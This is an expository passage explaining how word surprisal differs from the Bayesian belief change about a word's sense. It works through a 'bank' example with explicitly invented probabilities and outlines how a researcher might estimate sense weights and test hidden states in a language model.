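Surprisal concerns a single position. Li and Futrell note that it equals the KL divergence from the model's prediction to certainty about the word that appeared. But it reflects everything unexpected about that word, and a researcher studying ambiguity needs only the part related to word sense.

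Suppose that after "The bank was", the probability of the money sense is 0.7 and that of the river sense is 0.3. "Muddy" has a probability of 0.001 if the bank is a lender and 0.02 if it is a riverbank. Its overall probability is

P("muddy") = 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.0067

Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the river sense:

P(river | "muddy") = 0.3 × 0.02 / 0.0067 = 0.90

The belief change is the KL divergence of the new sense probabilities from the old ones:

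0.896 · ln(0.896 / 0.3) + 0.104 · ln(0.104 / 0.7) = 0.78 nats

The surprisal of "muddy" is −ln(0.0067), or 5.0 nats, so most of the surprise isn't about the sense. The other 4.2 nats are the average surprisal that "muddy" would have if the sense were already known, weighted by the new probabilities:

0.896 × 3.91 + 0.104 × 6.91 = 4.2 nats

Even a reader who knew the sentence was about a riverbank would not have been sure that the next word was "muddy". Lindborg, Musiolek and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction between knowing the meaning and predicting the word in *N400 amplitudes as Bayesian surprise at the level of meaning*, where they treat the N400 brain response as a change in beliefs about meaning.

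Surprisal can also rank cues in the wrong order. The table adds two words with invented probabilities.

| Word after "The bank was" | P(word), money sense | P(word), river sense | Surprisal | New P(river) | Belief change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "muddy" | 0.001 | 0.02 | 5.0 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| "unusual" | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 5.0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| "steep" | 0.0002 | 0.08 | 3.7 | 0.99 | 1.16 |

"Unusual" is exactly as surprising as "muddy" but doesn't change the belief about the sense. "Steep" is less surprising than either and changes the belief the most. With these starting probabilities, even a word that made the river sense certain would change the belief by only −ln(0.3), or 1.2 nats.

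In a real model, a researcher could estimate these probabilities by replacing "bank" with words that have only one of its senses. If "muddy" has a probability of 0.02 after "The riverbank was", 0.001 after "The lender was" and 0.0067 after "The bank was", the model's prediction is consistent with a weight of

(0.0067 − 0.001) / (0.02 − 0.001) = 0.3

on the river sense. The substitutes differ from "bank" in more than their meaning, so a single cue could easily give an impossible weight, such as one above 1. Fitting one weight to hundreds of possible next words would be more reliable, and a poor fit would suggest that the model isn't simply mixing the two senses.

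The researcher could then compare the hidden states with these estimates. Across many cues, the state at a later shared word should change more for cues that cause a large belief change than for equally surprising cues that cause a small one, such as "unusual". If it changed by the same amount for both, the measure would be tracking surprise, or just the presence of a new word.
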